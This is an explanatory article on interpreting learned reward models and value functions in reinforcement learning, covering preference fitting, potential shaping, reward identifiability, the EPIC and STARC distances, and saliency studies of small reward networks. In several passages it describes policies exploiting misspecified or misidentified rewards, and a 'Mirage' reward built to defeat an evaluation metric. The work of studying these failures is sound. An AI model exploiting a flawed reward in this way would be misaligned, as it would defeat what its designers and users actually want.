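# Interpretability of Learned Reward Models and Value Functions

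## What are reward models and value functions, and what would it mean to understand one?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Training changes the policy so that later actions bring more reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. Its reward function gives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and one policy it might learn is "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

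The task determines the possible situations, the available actions and how the world responds, but somebody has to craft the reward, as Yu, Wan and colleagues point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For a simulated walking robot, researchers wrote by hand a sum that rewarded surviving and moving forward and penalised effort. Nobody has a comparable sum for "a helpful answer to this question", so developers instead collect human judgements and fit a function to them, usually a neural network. This function, called a reward model, then supplies the reward.

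Anyone who reads code can check the walking robot's reward and object to a term, but a neural reward model consists of fitted numbers, with no line that corresponds to "moving forward". Work on this kind of problem is called interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for attempts to find out what a model has learned and what makes it act as it does, where watching its outputs would not be enough. Learned rewards are an unusual target for interpretability because what the model has learned is supposed to be what people want.

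### Three places in a row

In this example, an agent moves among three places in a row, A, B and C. At each step it can move to a neighbouring place or stay where it is. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives 0.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

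The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next reward counts, and the closer gamma is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. According to Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, researchers discount because it is mathematically the simplest way to handle an agent that may act for an unbounded number of steps. Here gamma is 0.9.

A value function gives the return to expect from a situation $s$ if the agent follows a policy $\pi$ from there on:

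$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

Suppose the policy is "always step towards C". From B the agent collects 1 immediately, so V(B) = 1. From A it collects 0 and then 1 a step later, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (These values have nothing to do with "values" in the moral sense. They are forecasts.)

Suppose instead that the policy at A moves to B half the time and otherwise stays put. Then V(A) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(A), which gives about 0.82. V(A) is the same if the policy always tries to move to B but the floor is slippery and a step from A fails half the time. It is also the same if the policy always moves and every step succeeds, but gamma is 0.82 instead of 0.9. Someone who sees only that V(A) = 0.82 and V(B) = 1 cannot tell which of these cases produced the values. The reward function is the same in all three: 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. It specifies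 what the designer wants, while the value function also depends on how the environment works, what the policy does and how much future rewards are discounted.

The reward is 0 both for stepping from A to B and for standing still, so a learner at A can't tell from the reward alone that moving is better. Many training algorithms therefore estimate a value function as they go and compare each step with the forecast, using the quantity $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. For the dithering agent at A, moving to B scores 0.9 − 0.82 = +0.08 and staying put scores −0.08, so training makes moving more likely. Once the policy has improved, the old forecast is out of date, because a value function is a forecast about one particular agent at one stage of its training. Lambert notes that the targets for a value function usually come from the current policy's own attempts and shift as the policy does.

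### How a reward model comes out of choices

People are better at saying which of two things they prefer than at giving consistent marks out of ten. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) brought learning from such comparisons into deep reinforcement learning. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, called it a tie, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. The reward model was trained to assign rewards that would explain these choices.

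To get from scores to choices one needs an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two items have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If the scores are 2 and 1, then $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, so the probability of preferring the first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, since only the difference matters. In chess, a gap in Elo ratings likewise corresponds to a probability of winning. A single score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the scale has no natural zero. The formula also treats a 73-to-27 split as a one-point gap whether it comes from one annotator wavering or a hundred annotators disagreeing.

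Fitting the model means adjusting its weights until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is $-\log P$ of the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the answer with score 2 and 1.31 if they picked the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other.

For language models, the items are answers to a prompt. Developers take a language model, add a small linear layer that turns its last internal state into one number, and train the whole model on pairs of answers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with the recipe that became standard, then used its methods for ChatGPT. Annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert puts the number of prompts at 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement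 learning that followed.

In that last stage the language model being trained is the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer as a whole, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. There is normally no discounting, because the complete answer counts as a single action. What the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

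Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and the second term (the KL divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to that starting model, while a small one lets it move further to raise the score, including toward answers that the reward model scores wrongly. So even in the standard recipe, the result depends on the starting model and $\beta$ as well as the score.

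By 2026 this is one of several training stages. Developers train reasoning models largely on tasks where a program can check the answer, and many of those runs drop the KL penalty. Developers still use learned reward models where no program can check the answer, and the published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage that combines program-checked and learned rewards.

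The distinction between reward and value is also unclear for process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning. People can label the steps by judging them, or developers can have a language model continue from each step many times and record how often it reaches the right answer. The second kind of label depends on how good that language model is at finishing the problem, so it is a forecast about a policy, much like V(A). Anyone who inspects a model trained on such labels should expect to find the same mixture in it, even though it is called a reward model.

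### The case for inspecting the reward

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave an early reason to study the reward model, even though people will use the trained system. It proposes learning what to achieve separately from how to achieve it. This separation helps with oversight: "If we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". It also lets developers ask whether a system misbehaved because the reward model was wrong or because the policy failed to do what a sound reward model called for.

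Behaviour alone often doesn't answer that question. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) observe that when a trained agent misses its goal, its behaviour can look the same whether the reward was bad or the training went wrong. They adapt an example in which a dashboard light comes on whenever a human driver brakes. A reward model fitted to this driving might learn to reward braking when the light is on, even though the light has nothing to do with why the person brakes. This reward looks fine on ordinary data. It would be better to catch the mistake by examining the reward before training a policy on it, and certainly before putting that policy in a car.

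Michaud and colleagues also argue that goals may be easier to describe than the means of reaching them. They use an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the driver's turns but can predict that the car will end up at the airport. They expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down, but think these objectives should stay about as complicated as they are now while the policies of more capable agents become harder and harder to follow. The advantage of studying the goal rather than the policy should therefore increase with time.

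The argument is attractive, but they present it as an expectation, without measurements. It fits the example of the three places well, because the reward there is one short sentence however large the map becomes. It fits language models less well. The reward model for a language model is itself a language model with one layer added, the same kind of network as the policy. It also has to recognise what it rewards. To score a proof for correctness, it must in some way tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and that ability can't be described in a short sentence. The goal "prefer correct proofs" may be simple, but an inspector has to examine the network that implements it, which is not simple. The argument fits value functions even less well, because the route to the airport is part of what a value function encodes.

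### What would count as understanding

People who call a model "interpretable" or "transparent" often mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticised papers for using the term without defining it, and distinguished several senses. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means guarantees about the training procedure, such as a proof that it converges to a unique solution. This matters less for understanding a reward model, because it concerns how the function was learned more than what it scores highly. Lipton treats post-hoc explanations separately. They may tell a user something useful about an output without showing how the model arrived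 at it, and they can be plausible but misleading.

Under these definitions, the usual ranking of model types by interpretability is not obvious. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to step through than a compact neural network. A linear model's weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton advises defining interpretability before making any claim about it.

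For reward models and value functions, four tests will do. Two of them are Lipton's, put in plainer words.

1. Calculation: the reader can work out the score of a given case by hand.
2. Meaning: the reader can say what each part of the function stands for.
3. Score prediction: shown a new case, the reader can tell roughly what it will score, or which of two cases will score higher, before anyone computes it.
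4. Behaviour prediction: the reader can tell what a system trained on the score would do.

A function can meet some of these criteria and not others. Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can calculate 0.7x − 1.3y, but if x and y are unlabelled outputs of another program, nobody can say what the result means. In a tree with ten thousand plainly worded branches, each branch is easy to understand, but the whole tree is too large for a person to work through. People can sometimes predict scores without being able to do the calculation or knowing what the parts mean. An annotator who has seen thousands of a model's scores may guess the next one well without having looked inside the model. Score prediction is also the easiest of the four to measure, since one can show people new cases and count how often they are right.

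The behaviour-prediction test applies only to functions that serve as training targets. A medical classifier's work ends with its output, whereas a reward feeds into a training process that has yet to run. We can add a fourth place, D, to the earlier example, one step from A on the far side from B. Entering D gives a reward of 0.95 and ends the episode. The reward function is then "1 for C, 0.95 for D, otherwise 0", which clearly passes the other three tests. With gamma at 0.9, an agent at A goes to D, because 0.95 is more than the 0.9 that C's reward is worth one step later. With gamma at 0.99, C is worth 0.99 and the agent goes there. A reader needs the map and the discount to predict this, and might well expect the agent to head for C in both cases if given only the reward function.

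Conversely, two rewards with quite different numbers may produce the same behaviour. For example, potential shaping adds a particular kind of term built from a function of the state, but leaves the best policy unchanged. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their own tools can show when and how a reward's output changes but cannot directly predict how that change affects a policy, if at all.

None of the four tests measures whether the score is a good thing to reward. "One point for every minute the user stays on the site" does well on calculation, meaning and score prediction, and most people could make a fair guess at the behaviour, but it may still be a terrible thing to reward. Lipton retells the case of a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was accurate because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively,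 but using the model to decide who needs care first would have taken that treatment away from them. A doctor who can see the rule will spot the danger, but only by knowing how hospitals treat these patients, which the rule does not include.

Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose wishes the score should match. Even if that question were settled, checking a learned reward function against the true one would be difficult. EPIC measures the distance between the two, but as Michaud and colleagues remark, it needs the true function as an input, and people learn rewards from data when they cannot write that function down.

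## Can two different formulas encode the same preferences?

In the map with three places, the reward was 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. The right-hand column below gives a different reward for the same map, with gamma still 0.9.

| Move | Original reward | Rewritten reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to C | 1 | −4 |

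The agent should still walk to C, even though the right-hand column alone suggests that the designer wanted it at B and away from C. From A, the two steps bring 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, exactly as before. From B, entering C brings −4, which is better than either alternative. Staying at B forever gives a reward of −0.5 per step, for a discounted total of −5, and stepping back to A and remaining there also totals −5.

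The rewritten column is an example of potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). It starts from any function Φ (phi) that gives each situation a number, called its potential. The new reward adds the discounted potential of the place the agent reaches and subtracts the potential of the place it leaves:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

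In the table, Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0, so the agent collects 4.5 for arriving at B and pays 5 for leaving it. Over a whole episode the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Only the potential of the starting place remains in the return, and the agent can't change where it started. Every return from B is therefore 5 lower, however the agent acts, and every return from A is unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the converse, that any rewrite which shifts all returns from a given starting place by the same constant is potential shaping.

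Inspecting the value function instead doesn't solve the problem. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, under the rewritten reward, the best achievable return after each action available at s falls by Φ(s). In the example, V(B) drops from 1 to −4 while V(A) stays at 0.9, so the value function ranks B below A even though the rewritten reward seems to favour B.

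Designers use shaping to speed up learning, since an agent rewarded for partial progress doesn't have to stumble on the goal first. Shaping is easy to get wrong. If the designer gives a reward of 4.5 for each step from A to B but omits the penalty for leaving B, walking to C yields a total of 5.4, while shuttling between A and B forever yields about 23.7. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. They also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the environment.

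In tasks that end, the one condition on potentials is that the final state must have potential 0. If Φ(C) were −5 and the other potentials were 0, entering C would give a reward of −3.5, no later step would make up the difference, and the agent would do best never to finish.

### Changes that are safe on one map only

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogued the changes to a reward that leave various things the same, such as the best policy or the pattern of people's choices. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number preserve the best policy in every environment. (With the KL penalty used for language models, multiplication is not quite harmless, because doubling the score has the same effect as halving β.)

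Adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves preferences unchanged in a task that never ends, because it amounts to shaping with a constant potential. But it changes them on the A-B-C map, where entering C ends the episode. If we add 1 to every step, entering C from B brings 2, while staying at B forever brings 10.

Other changes are harmless only as long as the environment works the same way. Suppose again that the floor is slippery and a step from A fails half the time. The designer now gives a reward of +10 when the step fails and −10 when it succeeds. The average reward for the step is still 0, so no policy's expected return changes. But if someone dries the floor, every step from A to B gets −10, and the agent does best to stay at A. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping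 the average fixed. It also allows any reward for moves that can't happen, such as a jump from A to C, but those rewards would matter if someone built a shortcut that made the jump possible.

They prove that if the training data leave redistribution open, a reward function that fits the data perfectly can give each action any average reward wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. The proof needs rewards that depend on where the agent ends up. Rewards that depend only on the current place and the action fall outside the proof, but they have a related problem. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a shaped reward may stop being equivalent to the original when the dynamics change. On the A-B-C map, a reward of this kind might store 4.5 for "step right from A", which was the correct shaped figure while that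 step led to B. If a wall goes up to the right of A, proper shaping would give 0 for the failed step, but the stored figure is still 4.5, so the agent does best to walk into the wall forever.

If only the best policy has to stay the same, the reward can change in even more ways. Suppose the map has the extra place D next to A, and D gives a reward of 0.5. An agent at A goes to C, which is worth 0.9 from there. It would also go to C if D's reward were −3. But if the way to C is closed, the agent goes to D under the first reward and avoids it under the second. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case to argue against the usual way of evaluating a learned reward, which is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Good behavior shows that the reward ranks the right option first, but gives little evidence about how it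 ranks the others.

### What people's choices can settle

Fitting a reward to data can at best narrow the possibilities to the set of rewards that would have produced the same data. Skalse and colleagues worked out how large this set is for several kinds of data, assuming unlimited data.

| What the learner sees | What stays open |
|---|---|
| How often people prefer one clip to another, for every pair of possible clips | Rewards for impossible moves |
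| The same, for whole episodes only | Potential shaping with one potential for all starting places; rewards for unreachable moves |
| Which clip is better, from judges who never err | Rewards for impossible moves and the scale, and in some environments more |
| How an expert acts who errs at random, less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
| How a perfect expert acts | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

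Judges who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the scores than judges who never do, because the Bradley–Terry assumption ties the rate of mistakes to the gap between the scores. If people pick the better clip 73% of the time, the gap is one point, but if they always pick it, the gap could be anything above zero. This inference holds only if people really make mistakes in the pattern that the formula describes.

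Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two A-B-C rewards. Suppose people compare a clip in which the agent steps from A to B with one in which it stays at A. The original reward gives both clips 0, so people who judged by it would split evenly. The rewritten reward gives them 4.5 and 0, so about 99% of people who judged by it would choose the first clip. Comparisons of whole episodes that start at A can't distinguish the rewards, because each episode has the same return under both.

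Real annotators would surely prefer the clip with the step to B, since it brings the agent closer to the goal. A reward model fitted to their choices then learns to reward progress, even if they only want the agent to reach C. Jenner and Gleave (2022) expect human feedback to be shaped in this way in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. A high learned reward for B may therefore reflect how people judge clips more than what they ultimately want.

 

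The ambiguity is simpler for language models. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to every score therefore leaves the fit unchanged. Suppose two answers to a tax question score 3 and 2, and two poems written for another prompt score 1 and −1. Subtracting 10 from both tax scores gives −7 and −8, which fit people's choices exactly as well. With either set of scores, annotators should prefer the better tax answer about 73% of the time and the better poem about 88% of the time. But the original scores of 3 and 1 don't show that the model rates the better tax answer above the better poem.

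The offset c(x) is a case of potential shaping in an episode with a single action, where the prompt is the starting state and c(x) is −Φ(x). The policy doesn't choose its prompts, so the offset doesn't affect which answers are best. But it matters to a developer who discards all answers below a fixed score, or who compares average scores on two sets of prompts. A trained network gives every prompt a definite offset, but that offset comes from the network's starting weights and the course of training. To determine it from human judgement, developers would need another kind of data, such as comparisons across prompts or ratings on an absolute scale.

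### Preferences or mistakes?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how people turn preferences into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The learner has to infer both from the person's behaviour.

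Suppose a woman walks from A to B and on to C. Several pairs explain this:

- She wants to reach C and plans well.
- She wants to avoid C and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing in particular and would walk this way whatever the rewards were.
- She wants to make each of these moves for its own sake, and never looks further ahead than the next one.

Any reward can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward and output the behaviour. Watching the woman on more maps may not help, since each of these explanations can be extended to fit whatever she does there. Guessing wrong can be serious, because whatever policy a helper adopts, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

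Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper on the most common objection, that the first explanation is simpler. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying any pair's planner to its reward yields the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two explanations in the list need only a few lines on top of the behaviour, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so "wants C, plans well" and "wants to avoid C, plans backwards" are about equally simple.

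A realistic planner, on the other hand, has to include many details about human biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. They prove the other steps for programming languages in which the basic operations are short.

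Critics reply that the same argument would also rule out identifying the laws of physics. Physicists explain what they observe by laws together with initial conditions, and there are degenerate explanations there too, such as "no laws, and a very long list of everything that happens". If simplicity can pick out the real laws, perhaps it can also pick out the real preferences. One answer is that there probably are simple laws of physics, but a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function, and then the simplest way to predict what people do would not mention planners or rewards at all. This answer seems right, but it makes the problem worse for anyone who wants a reward function, because a perfect predictor of human choices could still leave open which choices were mistakes.

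Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. A learner needs some of these assumptions built in, and Bradley–Terry is one of them. It treats errors as random, and as rarer when the difference in reward between two options is large. If annotators consistently favor a confident tone in a way they wouldn't endorse on reflection, the fitted reward model will reward confidence. Someone inspecting the formula may well find that term, but nothing there identifies it as a bias.

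### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Shaping and scale are easier to deal with, because the changes that don't affect preferences are known exactly and a comparison can remove them first. Simply subtracting one reward from the other is unreliable, because two copies of a reward at different scales can be arbitrarily far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but lead to opposite policies.

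The distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), has two steps. The first puts each reward into a standard form. Write m(x) for the average reward of a move from place x, with the action and the place reached drawn at random, and $\bar{m}$ for the average of m over the places. The standard form is then

$$R_{\text{std}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

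The last three terms cancel any shaping in the reward. In the A-B-C example, shaping added 4.5 to the step from A to B. If all nine moves among the three places count equally, including moves the map doesn't allow, the same shaping changes the three correction terms by −3.15, −1.5 and +0.15, for a total of −4.5.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of moves and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Scale doesn't affect this distance, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. When rewards depend only on the place reached, the first step just subtracts a constant, so the raw rewards give the same correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a shortcut of this kind to compare simple goal-based rewards with those from CLIP, a network that matches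 images with text.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where they knew the true reward, measuring distances on moves from an agent acting at random. A reward model fitted to comparisons had a distance of 0.069 from the true reward. Policies trained on it scored −5.57 on the true reward, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward itself. Two reward models learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them scored −27.3 and −30.7. The same pattern held in a second maze with the wall in a different position.

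The researchers also built a reward to defeat the method. "Mirage" equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On moves from the random agent, its distance was 0.017, lower than any learned model's, yet policies trained on it scored −30.4. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the researchers mixed random moves with an expert's, so that the sample reached the far side of the wall. EPIC guarantees that a small distance means a small loss, but the guarantee weakens when the sample rarely includes the moves that the trained policies make. It is hard to ensure that the sample covers those moves before the policies have been trained.

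EPIC deliberately scores impossible moves, because they may become possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this means querying a learned reward on inputs unlike anything in its training data, where its output may be inaccurate. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, go further towards a particular environment and use its dynamics throughout. Their distances take three steps: standardise each reward, divide it by its overall size, and measure how far apart the results are. One way to standardise is to pick any policy π, compute its value function under the given reward, and take

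$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\right]$$

This averages over the places an action may lead to, so it removes redistribution as well as shaping. With the policy "always step towards C", both columns of the first table become the same list: 0 for each step towards C, −0.09 for staying at A, −0.1 for staying at B and −0.19 for stepping back from B to A. Skalse and colleagues prove that their distances give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, and that EPIC gives neither for loss as they define it. Because the average depends on the environment, a distance that is small in one environment may not be small in another.

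When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. This helps against errors specific to one method, but models trained on data from the same biased annotators can agree and still be wrong.

### Rewriting a reward before reading it

A standard form for comparison is not necessarily a good form to read. The list of 0, −0.09, −0.1 and −0.19 penalises mistakes and gives no sign that C is the goal. Jenner and Gleave search for the readable version directly. They keep the learned reward as it is, add potential shaping, and adjust the potential until the result is as simple as possible:

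$$\min_{\Phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[f\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)\right]$$

Here f(x) is |x| or log(1 + |x|), so the search favours rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere. A second version penalises the change in reward from one step to the next and favours smooth rewards. The method only requires querying the reward, so it works on any network. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several measures of simplicity and showing the user all the results, because a reward can be easy to read for different reasons.

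The A-B-C map shows why one measure isn't enough. Over the five moves in the table, the average absolute reward is 2.8 for the rewritten column and 0.2 for the original, so the search moves in the right direction. But the average for the list of penalties is only 0.076, so the search would end there instead of at "1 for entering C". The measure depends on the size of the rewards, whereas a reader would probably count how many are not zero.

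The method did much better on larger maps. Jenner and Gleave used 10 × 10 grids, one with a reward of 1 at a goal in the corner and one with a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both rewards with several kinds of shaping, including a random potential that made the picture unreadable. In each case the search recovered a reward close to the original.

Learned rewards were harder to make readable. When Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on simulated comparisons in the same grids, the rewrite tended to make the goal stand out somewhat more, but the pictures remained noisy and hard to understand. Rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the rewrite made the learned rewards much simpler, especially when the simulated judges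 had given credit for progress, though some noise remained. Since the same method cleaned up shaped copies of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave attribute the remaining noise to real errors in what the models had learned. The method is therefore useful even when it doesn't produce a readable formula, because it distinguishes rewards that only look strange from those that are wrong.

They also name a limitation that applies to every equivalence in this section. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how easy that policy is to find, which is why designers use it. A training run that stops before reaching the best policy may therefore produce a different policy under the simplified reward than under the one the developers used.

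## What can be learned by inspecting a small neural reward network?

Jenner and Gleave's rewriting method needs only a reward's outputs. Two years earlier, Michaud and colleagues had applied interpretability tools to the reward networks themselves. As far as they knew, they were the first to use such tools on learned reward functions. They chose small grid environments and Atari games, where they knew the true reward and could check whether a network had learned it. They also made the learning easy by training the networks to predict the true reward for each move an expert policy made, with that reward given as the label. Training on noisy human comparisons would presumably have produced worse rewards.

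### Saliency, blurring and altered inputs

Gradient saliency measures how fast the predicted reward R changes when one input x changes slightly, which is the derivative ∂R/∂x. If the reward were 3x + 0.1y, the gradients would be 3 and 0.1, so a saliency map would show x brightly and y faintly. In a neural network, the gradients differ between situations, so each map applies only to one move and small changes around it.

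In Atari games, a single pixel rarely matters because objects such as a ball or a submarine cover many pixels. The researchers therefore blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. Blurring removes information about an object's exact position and, if the input consists of several frames, its motion.

Both methods produce a heat map of the pixels that the output is sensitive to. The heat map doesn't show which rule the network uses, because many different rules depend on the same pixels, so the reader has to guess. To test the guess, the researchers built inputs by hand on which the guessed rule and the intended rule give different answers. These counterfactual inputs take more work and are of little use without a hypothesis. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar division in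 later work on trained agents, where it finds that researchers have used saliency maps mainly to explore.

### A network that rewarded the goal's absence

The grid was an 11 × 11 greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward was 1 when the agent reached the goal and covered it, and 0 otherwise. The network received the images from before and after each move.

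A correct calculation requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it, and the goal's position then has to come from the earlier image. But the gradients were far larger for the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This shortcut is always right on the training data, because the goal disappears only when the agent covers it. They then tried three altered inputs.

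| Altered input | True reward | Guessed rule | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | 0 | A large negative number |

The network clearly had the wrong rule, but the last row doesn't quite match the guess either. The network seems instead to start from 1 and subtract something for each goal in view.

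Inspection had succeeded up to this point, but the researchers then trained policies in a second grid, with goals in both corners. There the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, when the correct values were 1 and 0. Policies trained on the learned reward still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true one, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching it. As with the rewritten rewards earlier, different reward values can lead to the same behaviour. An inspector who had warned against using the network in this grid would have understood its rule correctly but wrongly predicted that it would produce worse policies.

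Michaud and colleagues also imagined a grid where the rule would fail badly. It contains an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn no true reward. The saliency map is the same whether the network will be used in this grid or in the harmless one with two goals. To tell the two cases apart, an inspector has to know both the rule and what the new environment allows the agent to do.

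### The score on the screen

In the Atari experiments, the reward was 1 whenever the player scored a point. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, blurring the ball changed the predicted reward most, which makes sense because a ball far from the bricks can't score. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the prediction was most sensitive to the score display.

Breakout has a score display too, but it updates one step after a point is scored. In Seaquest the display changes immediately, so the network can predict the reward by detecting a change in pixels, without reading the digits. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's predictions stayed correct, but the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They recommend removing the display whenever Atari games are used to test reward learning.

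They then trained policies with and without the display. The learned rewards in the table all come from networks trained with the display present.

| Game and screen | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with score | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, without score | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, with score | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, without score | 934.0 | 540.0 |

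Michaud and colleagues correctly emphasise that the Seaquest reward could still train a policy after losing its main feature. But in every row, the learned reward led to much lower returns than the true reward, so "about as good as the true reward" holds for the grids and not for Atari. The heat maps had surprisingly little to do with the size of this shortfall. The Breakout network relied on a sensible feature, yet its policies reached only 39% and 35% of the true reward's return, compared with 41% and 58% for Seaquest. Even the true reward produced much lower returns without the display, so chance may account for some of these differences.

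They say the problem is that the tools treat every change in output as equally important, even a harmless change of scale. They describe the tools as conservative, flagging major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They also warn that finding nothing does not guarantee safety.

### A faint gradient that ruined a policy

Wrong rules are not always so harmless. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The inputs were mostly named quantities, such as joint speeds and distances. The networks did very well on comparisons held back for testing.

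| Task | Test accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the good ones, so the reinforcement learning had done its job.

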